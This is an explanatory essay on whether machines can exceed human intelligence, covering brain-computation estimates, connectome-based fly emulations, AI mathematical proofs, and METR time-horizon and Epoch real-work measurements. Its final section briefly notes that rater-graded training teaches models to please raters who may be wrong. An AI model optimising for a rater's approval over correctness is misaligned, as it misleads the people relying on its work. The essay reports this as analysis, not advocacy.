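The human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and runs on about 20 watts. It shows that a physical object can think at the human level, unless the mind isn't physical. It doesn't show that a computer could do the same, that engineers could work out how to build one that does, or that anything could think better than a person.

### Chalmers's arguments from emulation and evolution

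The emulation argument, one of Chalmers's two arguments from the brain to machine intelligence, has three premises: the brain is a machine, people will eventually be able to emulate it, and an emulated brain would be an AI. Emulating a brain means simulating its internal processes closely enough to roughly reproduce its behavior. To support the first premise, Chalmers points out that every other organ seems to consist of parts that obey physical laws. The second follows if computers can simulate any physical process, as the physical Church–Turing thesis implies.

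The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus objected that brains don't work by following symbolic rules. Chalmers replies that they could still be machines of another kind, such as networks, which engineers could also build. Searle objects that an emulation would understand nothing, but this wouldn't change how well it performed. Chalmers thinks the most important objection is that something non-physical influences the brain and no machine can imitate it. He is sympathetic to some theories on which consciousness isn't physical, but he sees little evidence for this claim. He adds that nobody knows enough about the brain to settle the matter entirely.

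A perfect copy of a brain would be no cleverer than the original. To exceed the human level, people would have to run emulations on faster hardware, have many of them work together, or modify them. All three would be easier with software than with living tissue.

Evolution produced human intelligence without intelligence or foresight. People have both, so they should be able to produce it too, and much faster. A doubter can reply that evolution needed extraordinary luck, or a history too complicated to repeat.

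Crows and octopuses both solve novel problems, though the ancestors of crows separated from ours more than 300 million years ago and those of octopuses more than 500 million years ago. Evolution seems to have produced clever animals several times, so luck probably doesn't explain most of the route to human intelligence. It could still explain the last part, since only one surviving species does science.

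Evolution's search was also enormous. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated that all the nervous systems in evolutionary history had together performed about 10^41 FLOP. A data center with the power of Colossus 2, filled with H100 chips, could perform roughly 10^21 FLOP a second and would need about three trillion years to match that. Engineers therefore can't rerun evolution and need a much more efficient search. Training algorithms provide one because they calculate which way to adjust each weight, whereas mutations are random. Nobody knows how much of the 10^41 FLOP this saves.

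### Estimating the brain's computation

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020), also written for Open Philanthropy, is the most thorough attempt to answer that question. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts to estimate how many FLOP per second would be enough, with the right software, to perform any mental task a brain can. The answer may be far above the minimum needed for those tasks. For example, multiplying two ten-digit numbers occupies a person's whole brain for minutes, but a pocket calculator can do it with almost no computation.

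His summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), describes four methods.

| Method | Starting point | Operations a second for a whole brain |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | Signals between neurons | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Functional | A simple account of the retina | 10^12 to 10^15 |
| Functional | Neural networks that predict the retina's output | 10^16 to 10^20 |
| Functional | Image recognition in the visual cortex | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 |
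| Limit | The brain's power supply and Landauer's limit | At most 10^19 to 7 × 10^21 |
| Communication | Traffic between neurons | About 10^14, or 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |

Carlsmith gives most weight to the mechanistic method. Neurons communicate by electrical pulses called spikes, which pass to other neurons at junctions called synapses. The brain has between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses, and Carlsmith thinks a typical neuron spikes once every one to ten seconds, so spikes arrive at synapses 10^13 to 10^15 times a second. A simple model of how one arrival affects the receiving neuron takes about one FLOP, and he allows up to 100 in case the process is more complicated. This gives a total of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP a second. Modelling when each of the brain's 10^11 neurons spikes, at 100 to a million FLOP a second per neuron, gives the same range. He expects learning to fit within this range too, and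 slower chemical signals to add little.

The functional method starts from a part of the brain whose work computers can already do, then scales up to the whole brain. Moravec estimated that a computer could do the retina's job with a billion calculations a second, assuming that the retina only detects edges and motion. But the retina also does other things, such as anticipating where a moving object will go, and neural networks that predict its output need 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP a second. The whole brain is between a thousand and a million times larger than the retina, depending on whether one compares weight, neurons, synapses or energy, so the method multiplies one uncertain number by another. The estimate from the visual cortex relies on what Carlsmith calls "very made-up" guesses about how much of that cortex is used to recognise images.

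The limit method calculates how many operations 20 watts could power at Landauer's limit. This isn't a strict upper bound, because the brain might reach its results by steps that erase fewer bits. The communication method compares the brain's internal traffic with that of computers and assumes that a well-designed machine has computing power to match its traffic. Comparing the brain with supercomputers gives a higher figure than comparing it with a single chip.

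Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP a second is more likely than not to be enough, and that there is less than a 10 percent chance that the task requires more than 10^21. He warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have been unusually sympathetic to low figures. Some detailed models of single neurons would imply about 10^21 for the whole brain, but many neurons seem to be redundant, so modelling every one may be unnecessary.

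A more recent figure is near the top of his range. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, estimate that simulating a mouse neuron takes 0.3 to 4 million FLOP a second. At that rate, simulating the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would take about 3 × 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP a second. But a machine might do the same tasks without simulating any neurons.

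### Comparison with chips and training runs

The H100 chip performs about 10^15 FLOP a second, the same as Carlsmith's middle figure for the brain. The table shows what each part of his range would imply, assuming electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. The last column compares the computation in a person's first 30 years with a training run of 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP, which is what 100,000 H100s would perform in 100 days at 20 percent of their capacity.

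| FLOP a second to match a brain | H100s needed | Power | Electricity per hour | Training run compared with 30 years of one brain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 0.01 | 7 watts | Under a tenth of a cent | 18,000 times as much |
| 10^15 | 1 | 700 watts | 7 cents | 180 times as much |
| 10^17 | 100 | 70 kilowatts | $7 | 1.8 times as much |

A large data center can probably do enough arithmetic to match a brain. Memory is a tighter constraint. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) calculates that recording the strength of every synapse would take about 50 terabytes. That would fill the memory of roughly 170 of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips, and large data centers have many times that number.

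The last column suggests that today's training methods are inefficient. If a brain needs 10^15 FLOP a second, people acquire their abilities with less than a hundredth of the computation in such a training run. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because people start with a brain that evolution designed. But it still suggests that better algorithms could achieve far more with the same chips, and AI systems doing AI research would look for those algorithms.

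### Whether people are near a ceiling

Chalmers does not find it very plausible that human intelligence is close to the maximum, though nothing above rules it out. He also doubts the weaker claim that more intelligent systems are possible but no easy path leads to them from systems like us. What biologists know about why the brain has its present size supports him.

The human brain makes up about 2 percent of the body's weight and uses about 20 percent of its energy at rest. In 2012 Karina Fonseca-Azevedo and Suzana Herculano-Houzel calculated that people living on raw food would have to eat for more than nine hours a day to support their brains, and suggested that cooking had removed this obstacle. Birth also limits brain size. The traditional explanation is that a baby's head has to fit through a pelvis narrow enough for walking. Holly Dunsworth and colleagues argued in the same year that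 the mother's metabolism, the limit Dettmers relies on, matters more, because late in pregnancy she is using energy about as fast as she can sustain. Biologists still disagree about which limit is reached first, but neither applies to a computer.

Herculano-Houzel also found that the human brain has about as many neurons as expected for a primate brain of its weight. She dissolved brain tissue into a liquid of cell nuclei, counted the nuclei in a sample and scaled up. In 2009 she and her colleagues reported a total of 86 billion neurons. Rodents' neurons get larger as their number increases, so a rodent brain with 86 billion would weigh about 35 kilograms. Humans seem to have benefited from the compact primate design and from having more neurons than any other primate.

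If enlarging an ape's brain was enough to produce human intelligence, enlarging it further might produce greater intelligence, but the evidence is mixed. An elephant has 257 billion neurons, three times as many as a person. Nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, which mainly coordinates movement, and its cortex has only about a third as many neurons as ours. Among people, a 2015 review by Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.24 between brain volume and IQ. Some of the difference between people and apes must come from language and accumulated culture. The number of neurons matters, but it is unknown how much intelligence each additional billion would add.

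Speed is a clearer advantage for machines. Even fast neurons rarely fire more than a few hundred times a second, while an H100's clock ticks 1.83 billion times. This doesn't make the chip millions of times faster at thinking, because billions of neurons work at once. On Carlsmith's middle figure, one H100 could run a brain-sized computation at about human speed, and 1,000 could in principle run it 1,000 times faster. Events that take a thousandth of a second in a brain would then take a millionth of a second. Light travels only 300 metres in that time, so the chips would have to be close together.

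Loosemore (2011), in *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, distinguishes faster thought from deeper thought and argues that speed alone would be enough to transform science. His example is a machine that starts with school physics and arrives at relativity in a day. Einstein said he began thinking about the problem at 16, and he published at 26. At 1,000 times the speed, those ten years would take under four days. But Einstein also relied on decades of other people's experiments, which faster thinking would not have sped up.

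### Ten bits a second

Zheng and Meister measured the speed of human thought by the amount of information in people's deliberate behavior. One bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely options. A skilled typist produces 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist's rate is about 10 bits a second. Other activities have similar rates. A Rubik's cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, so identifying one takes about 65 bits. A champion who solved a cube blindfolded had studied it for 5.5 seconds, which is 12 bits a second. The highest rates in their survey, for reading and recognizing objects, are between 30 and 50 bits a second.

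The senses, by contrast, take in about a billion bits a second. Zheng and Meister can't explain why the brain reduces this by a factor of 100 million, or why people can follow only one train of thought at a time. Chess grandmasters consider moves one after another, although examining them all at once would clearly help. One suggestion is that brains first evolved to steer an animal through water towards food, and because the animal could be in only one place at a time, it had no use for several plans at once.

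*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) points out that the measure counts only information that changes the outcome of a task, so pressing a key harder adds nothing. According to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025), the neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the result "airtight" for conscious tasks but noted that counting unconscious processes such as walking could give much higher rates. The limit also may not be fixed. *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* (Lam and Zénon, 2021) found that people following a moving target processed more information as the task got harder.

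Ten bits a second is slow for a machine. A program that reads a 100,000-word novel in ten seconds takes in 50,000 bits a second by the measure used for typists. But the limit is on how much information people process, and ten bits of a mathematical proof can be worth more than a million bits of gossip. Zheng and Meister expect machines to excel at every task people now do, simply because computing power keeps growing. Their measurements show only that machines can process information faster, which is an advantage in research if they also use it well.

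### The case that the brain is hard to beat

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, argued on LessWrong in 2022 that the brain is close to the best energy efficiency physics allows for a machine that erases information and sends signals along wires. He thought this left little room for a machine to make a sudden leap by improving its own hardware.

Measurements show that real neurons use far more energy per bit than Landauer's limit, the absolute minimum. According to *Brain activity and cognition*, a 2015 review, blowflies use about 5 × 10^-14 joules to process one bit of visual information, roughly 17 million times the limit. Cannell argues that the gap exists because a reliable signal takes more energy than the minimum and because most of the energy goes into sending the signal somewhere. Reliability might account for a factor of 100, which leaves a factor of more than 100,000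 for wiring and everything else. Critics, including the physicist Steven Byrnes, replied that the energy needed to send a bit along a wire depends on the wire and the voltage, so Cannell had described a limit of particular designs.

Cannell's argument is stronger when he compares brains with existing machines. If matching a brain takes 10^15 FLOP a second, the brain is about 35 times as efficient as an H100, but silicon at the efficiency limit that Ho and colleagues estimated would be six times as efficient as the brain. If matching a brain takes 10^17, even that silicon would be 17 times less efficient than the brain. So the brain may well be more efficient than any ordinary chip will ever be. But this matters little for an intelligence explosion, because data centers can use far more than the brain's 20 watts. A machine thousands of times less efficient than a brain would use $7 of electricity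 an hour, which is still less than a scientist costs to employ.

Evolution's long history is also a reason to expect the brain to be well designed. Nervous systems have been evolving for more than 500 million years, and any simple mutation that made them use less energy would probably have spread. But evolution changes a design only in small steps, each of which has to leave a working animal, so it could never start again with metal wires. Selection also favors animals that leave more descendants, which seldom requires skill at advanced mathematics.

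The brain's greatest advantage may be how little data it needs. Children hear fewer than 100 million words by about the age of 13. Meta trained its Llama 3 model in 2024 on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), more than 100,000 times as much text. Zheng and Meister calculate that a person who absorbed 10 bits a second for 100 years without sleeping would take in less than four gigabytes. The genome could add at most 0.8 gigabytes, so everything that distinguishes an educated adult's brain from a random network of neurons might fit in less than five gigabytes.

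Humans' advantage over AI in learning from little data may be smaller than it looks. At a billion bits a second, a child's senses take in as much raw data in about a week as Llama 3's training text contained. Zheng and Meister know of no convincing way the brain could store much of it, but nobody has ruled that out. If people do learn from only a few gigabytes, a physical system can reach human ability with very little data. Current AI systems cannot do this, which is a weakness but also suggests how much they could still improve.

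### From a fly's wiring diagram to a working model

Neuroscientists are now testing the second premise of Chalmers's emulation argument on small animals. Zanichelli and colleagues require an emulation to do more than behave convincingly. A language model trained on someone's diary could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary left out, it would probably make one up. An emulation would have the actual memory because it would reproduce the processes inside the writer's brain.

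The first step is to make a connectome, a map of every neuron and synapse. Researchers stain a dead brain with heavy metals, cut it into extremely thin slices, photograph them with an electron microscope and use software to trace each neuron from one slice to the next. People then correct the software's mistakes. In 2024 the FlyWire project published a connectome of an adult female fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses, after 33 person-years of corrections.

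Philip Shiu and colleagues turned this map into a working model the same year. Each simulated neuron adds up the signals it receives, with older signals counting for less, and fires when the total reaches a threshold. All the neurons have identical properties, and the number of synapses between two neurons determines how strongly one affects the other. The researchers adjusted a single number, the effect of one synapse, until stimulating the sugar-sensing neurons made the neuron that extends the fly's mouthpart fire at the expected rate. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the model then got 91 percent of 164 experimental predictions right.

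This is a striking result for such a crude model, and it suggests that wiring alone determines much of what a fly does. But the tests concentrated on feeding and grooming, which biologists already understood well. Brains also vary very little from one fly to another. Mineault (2026) notes in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that wiring drives flies' behavior, whereas much of what the mammalian cortex does depends on learning.

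In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected a model of the fly's brain to a simulated body, which walked and groomed itself. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) reports that the model's synapses never change, so it can't form memories. A real fly can remember for some time that a potential mate rejected it.

*5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes a map, or connectome, of a male fly's entire central nervous system, which Google and the Janelia research campus announced in September 2026. The map covers about 166,000 neurons, including those in the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. Hobbyists soon posted videos of virtual flies playing video games. Mineault, a neuroscientist, examined these virtual flies and found that most did not run a full loop from the senses to movement. The fly that seemed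 to play the rhythm game Beat Saber had learned one song and barely used what it saw. In other demonstrations, the creators had trained a flexible program on top of the connectome, and that program produced most of the behavior.

Janelia's own researchers presented a more serious model in November 2026. They linked the nerve-cord map to a digital body with 96 leg muscles and thousands of sensory bristles, according to a Chinese news report, *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* (许, 2026). When they prompted the virtual fly to walk left or right, the neurons that carry commands from the brain showed activity like that seen in living flies making similar movements. Activating those neurons while the virtual fly walked forward made it turn.

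### The distance to a human brain

| Animal | Neurons | Largest synapse-level map |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 302 | Whole nervous system, first published in 1986 |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | Whole brain, both sexes |
| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre, 0.2 percent of the brain |
| Human | About 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, 0.00007 percent of the brain |

The mouse map, which the MICrONS project published in 2025, covers a piece of visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Before dissecting it, the researchers recorded tens of thousands of its neurons while the mouse watched videos, so others can compare wiring with activity in the same animal. The human sample contains about 16,000 neurons, and people have fully checked only 104 of them.

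A wiring diagram isn't enough to simulate a brain, because it leaves out how strong and how fast each synapse is, and which chemicals alter the behavior of whole regions. Modellers have to infer these from recordings of living brains, and nobody has yet recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons individually at the same time. Biologists have had the roundworm's wiring diagram for 40 years, but models of the worm still reproduce only some of its behaviors.

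Computing power is less of a problem. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse brain would take about 10^14 FLOP a second, which a single Blackwell Ultra chip can provide, though the model would need several times that chip's memory. Storing the images would be harder, because images of a human brain at the necessary resolution would take up more than two billion terabytes before compression.

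*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* suggests that researchers could faithfully capture brains of under a million neurons within the decade, for a few hundred million dollars. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that mapping a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million for the images and $7–21 billion for people to correct the tracing. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes human brain emulation as inevitable and likely a few decades away. The cost of mapping one neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first roundworm to about $100 for recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion, so the Allen Institute's forecast depends on the price falling at least another hundredfold.

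## Measured performance of AI systems against people

A working copy of a human brain is probably decades away, but engineers have built many machines that outperform people at particular tasks without copying the brain. Some critics think these successes could never amount to a machine that exceeds people, because they doubt that "exceed" has a clear meaning here.

### Whether "exceed" means anything

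*The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, a 2017 essay by Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired, argues that intelligence consists of many kinds of thinking, such as deduction, spatial reasoning and long-term memory, and that each can vary separately. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel and a gorilla by intelligence. A squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do. Kelly concluded that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase. He expected AI to produce many strange new kinds of mind, none of them simply above ours.

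Kelly is right that intelligence has no single scale, but some comparisons don't need one. Suppose a person scores 6, 7 and 5 on three abilities and a machine scores 9, 7 and 8. The machine is ahead however anyone weights the abilities, because it matches the person on one and scores higher on the other two. If the person's second score were 10, the result would depend on the weights, as it does for the squirrel and the gorilla. Mathematicians call this a partial order, in which some pairs can be ranked and others can't. A machine can therefore outperform people at every task on a list even if people disagree about how to measure intelligence. For an intelligence explosion, the list only has to cover the work of AI research.

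Kelly also observed that no single machine beats an average person at every physical task, even after 200 years of industry. But machines together do most of the world's heavy physical work, and specialised AI systems could divide up research in the same way. He argued from engineering that a mind built to do everything must do each thing less well than a specialist. That is a reason to expect specialised machines to beat general ones, but it is no reason to expect people to stay ahead, since they are generalists too.

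*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) proposes measuring intelligence differently, by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its built-in knowledge and experience. By this measure, skill at any one task is weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce it with enough data. AI systems did poorly for five years on the puzzles Chollet designed to test this efficiency, until OpenAI's o3 model solved about three quarters of them in December 2024. He and his colleagues have since published harder ones. The large amount of data that machines need could be a serious handicap in research, where a new problem comes with few examples. But where a system can practice extensively, an inefficient learner can still become more skilled than an efficient one.

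In December 2025 Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, said publicly that there is no such thing as general intelligence, because even human intelligence is highly specialised. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, replied publicly that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis said that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but that a brain can in principle learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data.

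LeCun answered with a calculation based on the optic nerve, which has about a million fibres. If each fibre is either on or off, there are 2^1,000,000 possible signals and 2^(2^1,000,000) ways to sort them into two classes. A brain with 10^14 synapses, each described with 32 bits, has at most 2^(3.2 × 10^15) different settings, so it can perform only a tiny fraction of these possible visual tasks. The calculation is correct, but as with the no-free-lunch theorems, nearly all of the tasks have no pattern and nobody would want to perform them. LeCun called the disagreement largely one of vocabulary, which seems right. A machine that specialised in the same things as people and was better at them could design its successor without being universally intelligent.

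### Games and self-play

Human intelligence is not the maximum at Go, which partly answers Kelly's question of why it could not already be the maximum. The version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol in 2016 first learned by imitating strong human players. Its 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with the rules and random moves. Before each move, it looked ahead at possible continuations, using a neural network's guesses about which moves were good and who was winning. This search usually found a better move than the network would have picked alone. DeepMind then trained the network to pick the moves the search had found and to predict the winner, and the improved network made the next search better.

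After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. DeepMind also trained a similar network on human games, which predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero but lost to it. Someone who played ten games a day for 50 years would play fewer than 200,000, so AlphaGo Zero was a slow learner by Chollet's measure, even though its training took only three days.

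Human examples don't limit a machine's performance where it can check its results automatically. The rules of Go determine who has won, so a Go program gets an accurate signal after every game, even when people can't understand its play. Superhuman play can still have weaknesses. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, beat a top Go program in 14 of 15 games with a trick that another program had discovered and that a human opponent would probably have noticed.

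### The Navier–Stokes problem

Mathematics also has strict rules for what counts as success, and it provides the strongest evidence that machines can outperform people at difficult intellectual work. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered a million dollars each since 2000. Only one of the seven had been solved before (*OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, Scientific American).

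The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid. For a fluid of density 1 that can't be compressed, they are

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = ν∇²u − ∇p + f, with ∇·u = 0

where u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure, ν its viscosity (internal friction) and f any outside force. The left side of the first equation is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid, and the right side adds up the forces on it. The open question was whether a flow that starts out smooth always stays smooth. OpenAI's proof shows that it doesn't have to, because a smooth outside force can drive some point in the fluid to infinite speed in a finite time. The equations therefore allow a finite-time singularity. Real water can't do this, since it consists of molecules.

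People devised the strategy, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa build a flow from infinitely many smooth layers. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) explained that each new layer adds small, rapid ripples, which the larger flow amplifies exponentially until they take over, just in time for the next layer. By 2023 the pair had used this method to make the Euler equations, the version for frictionless fluids, blow up. But when they combined the layers, the outside force became too irregular for the prize problem. They still needed a cascade with a smooth force.

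OpenAI first had nearly 100 agents work on the Euler equations for about 50 hours, and then had about 10,000 agents work on Navier–Stokes. The agents exchanged almost five million messages, or roughly one per agent every ten minutes, and had a proof after 88 hours. An OpenAI researcher estimated that the computation cost several million dollars.

Twelve hours before the announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had published closely related results, also with AI help. OpenAI says that rumors about their work prompted its attempt. Buckmaster has suggested that OpenAI benefited from work he did with its models, which the company denies. The dispute matters for credit but has little bearing on what machines can do, because a language model also generated the first proof of Buckmaster and Alpöge's Euler result. Either way, AI systems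 completed a step on which specialists had been stuck. Nobody knows whether the systems would have found the strategy without Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's work.

Another AI model spent 17 hours translating OpenAI's proof into Lean, a programming language for proofs. A Lean proof consists of steps so small that a program called the kernel can check each one. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended. In October 2026 Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showed that OpenAI's Lean proof does not correspond to its written proof, as Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. The Lean version still proves the theorem, but it doesn't show that the written proof is correct.

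Two months later, Tao reported in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu had written, with heavy use of AI, a readable proof that the Euler equations can blow up without an outside force. Alpöge and Buckmaster also proved this for Navier–Stokes, though their written account was still incomplete.

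### The Riemann hypothesis

On the same day, 20 November, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

where s is a complex number. The sum only has a value when the real part of s is above 1, but there is a standard way to extend the function to other numbers. It is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that at every other zero, the real part of s is exactly 1/2. This gives the best possible control over how far the number of primes can stray from its expected value, as Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, for instance, and the hypothesis guarantees that the usual formula is wrong by at most 1.1 million. It gives a similar guarantee for numbers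 far too large for anyone to count the primes below them.

A few months earlier, an Anthropic employee had asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the problem. It failed, but it proved that at least 67.2 percent of the zeros are where Riemann expected them, up from the previous record of 41.6 percent. Machines could solve the problem by the end of the year, so the failure did not reflect a lasting limit on what they can do.

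Alpöge, an expert in the field, worked with Claude repeatedly for months on the full proof. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Other results needed much less guidance. Torres notes that OpenAI released 377 mathematical results in October, most of which came from a single prompt.

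Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean instead of a paper, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors, and two independent tools confirmed that it proves exactly Mathlib's statement, not an easier one. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, then accepted every step.

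In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Michael Rubinstein (2026) reports that he checked the proof at the University of Waterloo and found that it relies only on Lean's three standard axioms. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, released a shorter version that also passed the check. It has about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length.

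Understanding the proof is taking longer. Rubinstein and three AI models had written a 265-page guide within two days, but it relies on thirteen intermediate claims that it doesn't prove. So mathematicians knew the hypothesis was true before anyone could explain why. Checking a proof can take much longer without AI. The same day, Ravi Vakil, a Stanford mathematician, posted a 940-page attempt at the same theorem that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Another mathematician had been reading it for months, but readers using AI models reported problems in it within about eight hours.

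Either proof is enough to refute the claim that no machine can contribute something new and essential to a famous problem, however many other attempts failed. Neither shows whether machines could do everything a mathematician does. Buckmaster called the Navier–Stokes result a "Deep Blue–Kasparov moment", after the 1997 match in which a chess computer beat the world champion. In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) ask whether mathematics is about to be "solved", as many people have said of chess. Chess players have a fixed goal, but mathematicians also decide which questions are worth asking, and a proof-checking kernel cannot check that choice.

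### Time horizons

Famous proofs are rare, so they are a poor guide to how fast machines are improving at ordinary work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced a more systematic measure, the time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time.

METR first pays experts to do a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and times them. It then has each model attempt the tasks, and fits a curve of the form

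p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the time horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. If b is 1, a model with a four-hour horizon succeeds on 80 percent of one-hour tasks and 20 percent of 16-hour tasks. The horizon does not measure how long the model works, and the model may finish a four-hour task in minutes. In a post with the same title, METR (2025) suggests why length predicts success so well. Models often have the skill for each step but have trouble putting many steps together.

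The best model of early 2025 had a time horizon of about 50 minutes. A year later, Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026), citing METR's update of November 2026, reports that horizons have doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and every three to four months since 2024. At the recent rate, horizons become 8 to 16 times as long each year.

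The figures for long tasks are rough. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. METR had few very long tasks, and had often estimated how long they would take people instead of timing anyone. The model also solved so many of the tasks that few were left to measure its limits. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added much longer tasks for the November update.

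A version of Kelly's objection applies to the trend. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that nobody has a scale on which each step represents the same amount of improvement, as each degree does on a thermometer. Going from one-hour to two-hour tasks may be a larger or smaller advance than going from 100-hour to 200-hour tasks. The measurements can show that one model is better than another and that models' horizons in human hours are growing exponentially, but not that intelligence is, because that would require the kind of scale that Kelly said doesn't exist.

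The time horizons may not hold outside METR's tests. Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons estimated from models' benchmark scores with figures OpenAI and Google had published about their internal work. At an 80 percent success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the gap comes from extrapolating one benchmark from others, but a factor of 33 suggests that real work is much harder for models than tidy test problems. If horizons double every three to four months, a 33-fold increase would take about a year and a half. Naam argues that the gap is widening, in which case closing it would take longer.

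### Real work and robots

Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects, and graded them by the standard it expects of employees. In October 2026 the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain that they expected lower scores than on ordinary benchmarks because benchmark designers favor tasks that are easy to grade, developers sometimes train models for the test, and a real job also requires the worker to gather background information and use several tools.

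The November round covered six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two on Epoch's combined benchmark index. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six met the employee standard.

A research group may be unusually strict when it grades its own kind of work, and one small organisation's tasks do not represent the whole economy. Even so, this is strong evidence that a model can get the top benchmark scores and still be unable to replace an employee. It is weak evidence about the limits of machines, because the best models had already met about two thirds of Epoch's criteria in October.

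Physical work has also been hard for machines. Moravec pointed out in 1988 that getting computers to do well on intelligence tests was easier than giving them a one-year-old's skill at seeing and moving. In 2019 OpenAI trained a robot hand to solve a Rubik's cube, with an ordinary program choosing the moves and the hand only carrying them out. After the equivalent of about 13,000 years of practice in simulation, the hand solved the hardest scrambles in only about one attempt in five. Robots have improved since then, so the result is better evidence of how much practice such skills take than of what robots can do now.

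Success in such tasks is easy to check, since the cube is either solved or not, but practice in the real world is slow. A robot that spent ten seconds on each attempt would need a year and a half to make 4.9 million attempts, the number of games AlphaGo Zero played in three days. Developers can use simulators or many robots at once, but simulators get some details of friction and soft materials wrong. Clumsy robots would hold back an intelligence explosion much more if it depended on building factories than if it depended on better software.

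### Tasks that are hard to grade

METR's November update also included tasks that call for judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one, models had to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

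The way developers train models probably explains much of this. Reinforcement learning needs a grade for each attempt. A program can run code or check a proof millions of times a day, but the only way to grade a research plan may be to carry it out and wait. Developers can ask people or other models to rate the plan, but then they are training the model to please the rater, who may be wrong. Epoch AI found that recent progress had sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, and warned that it may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

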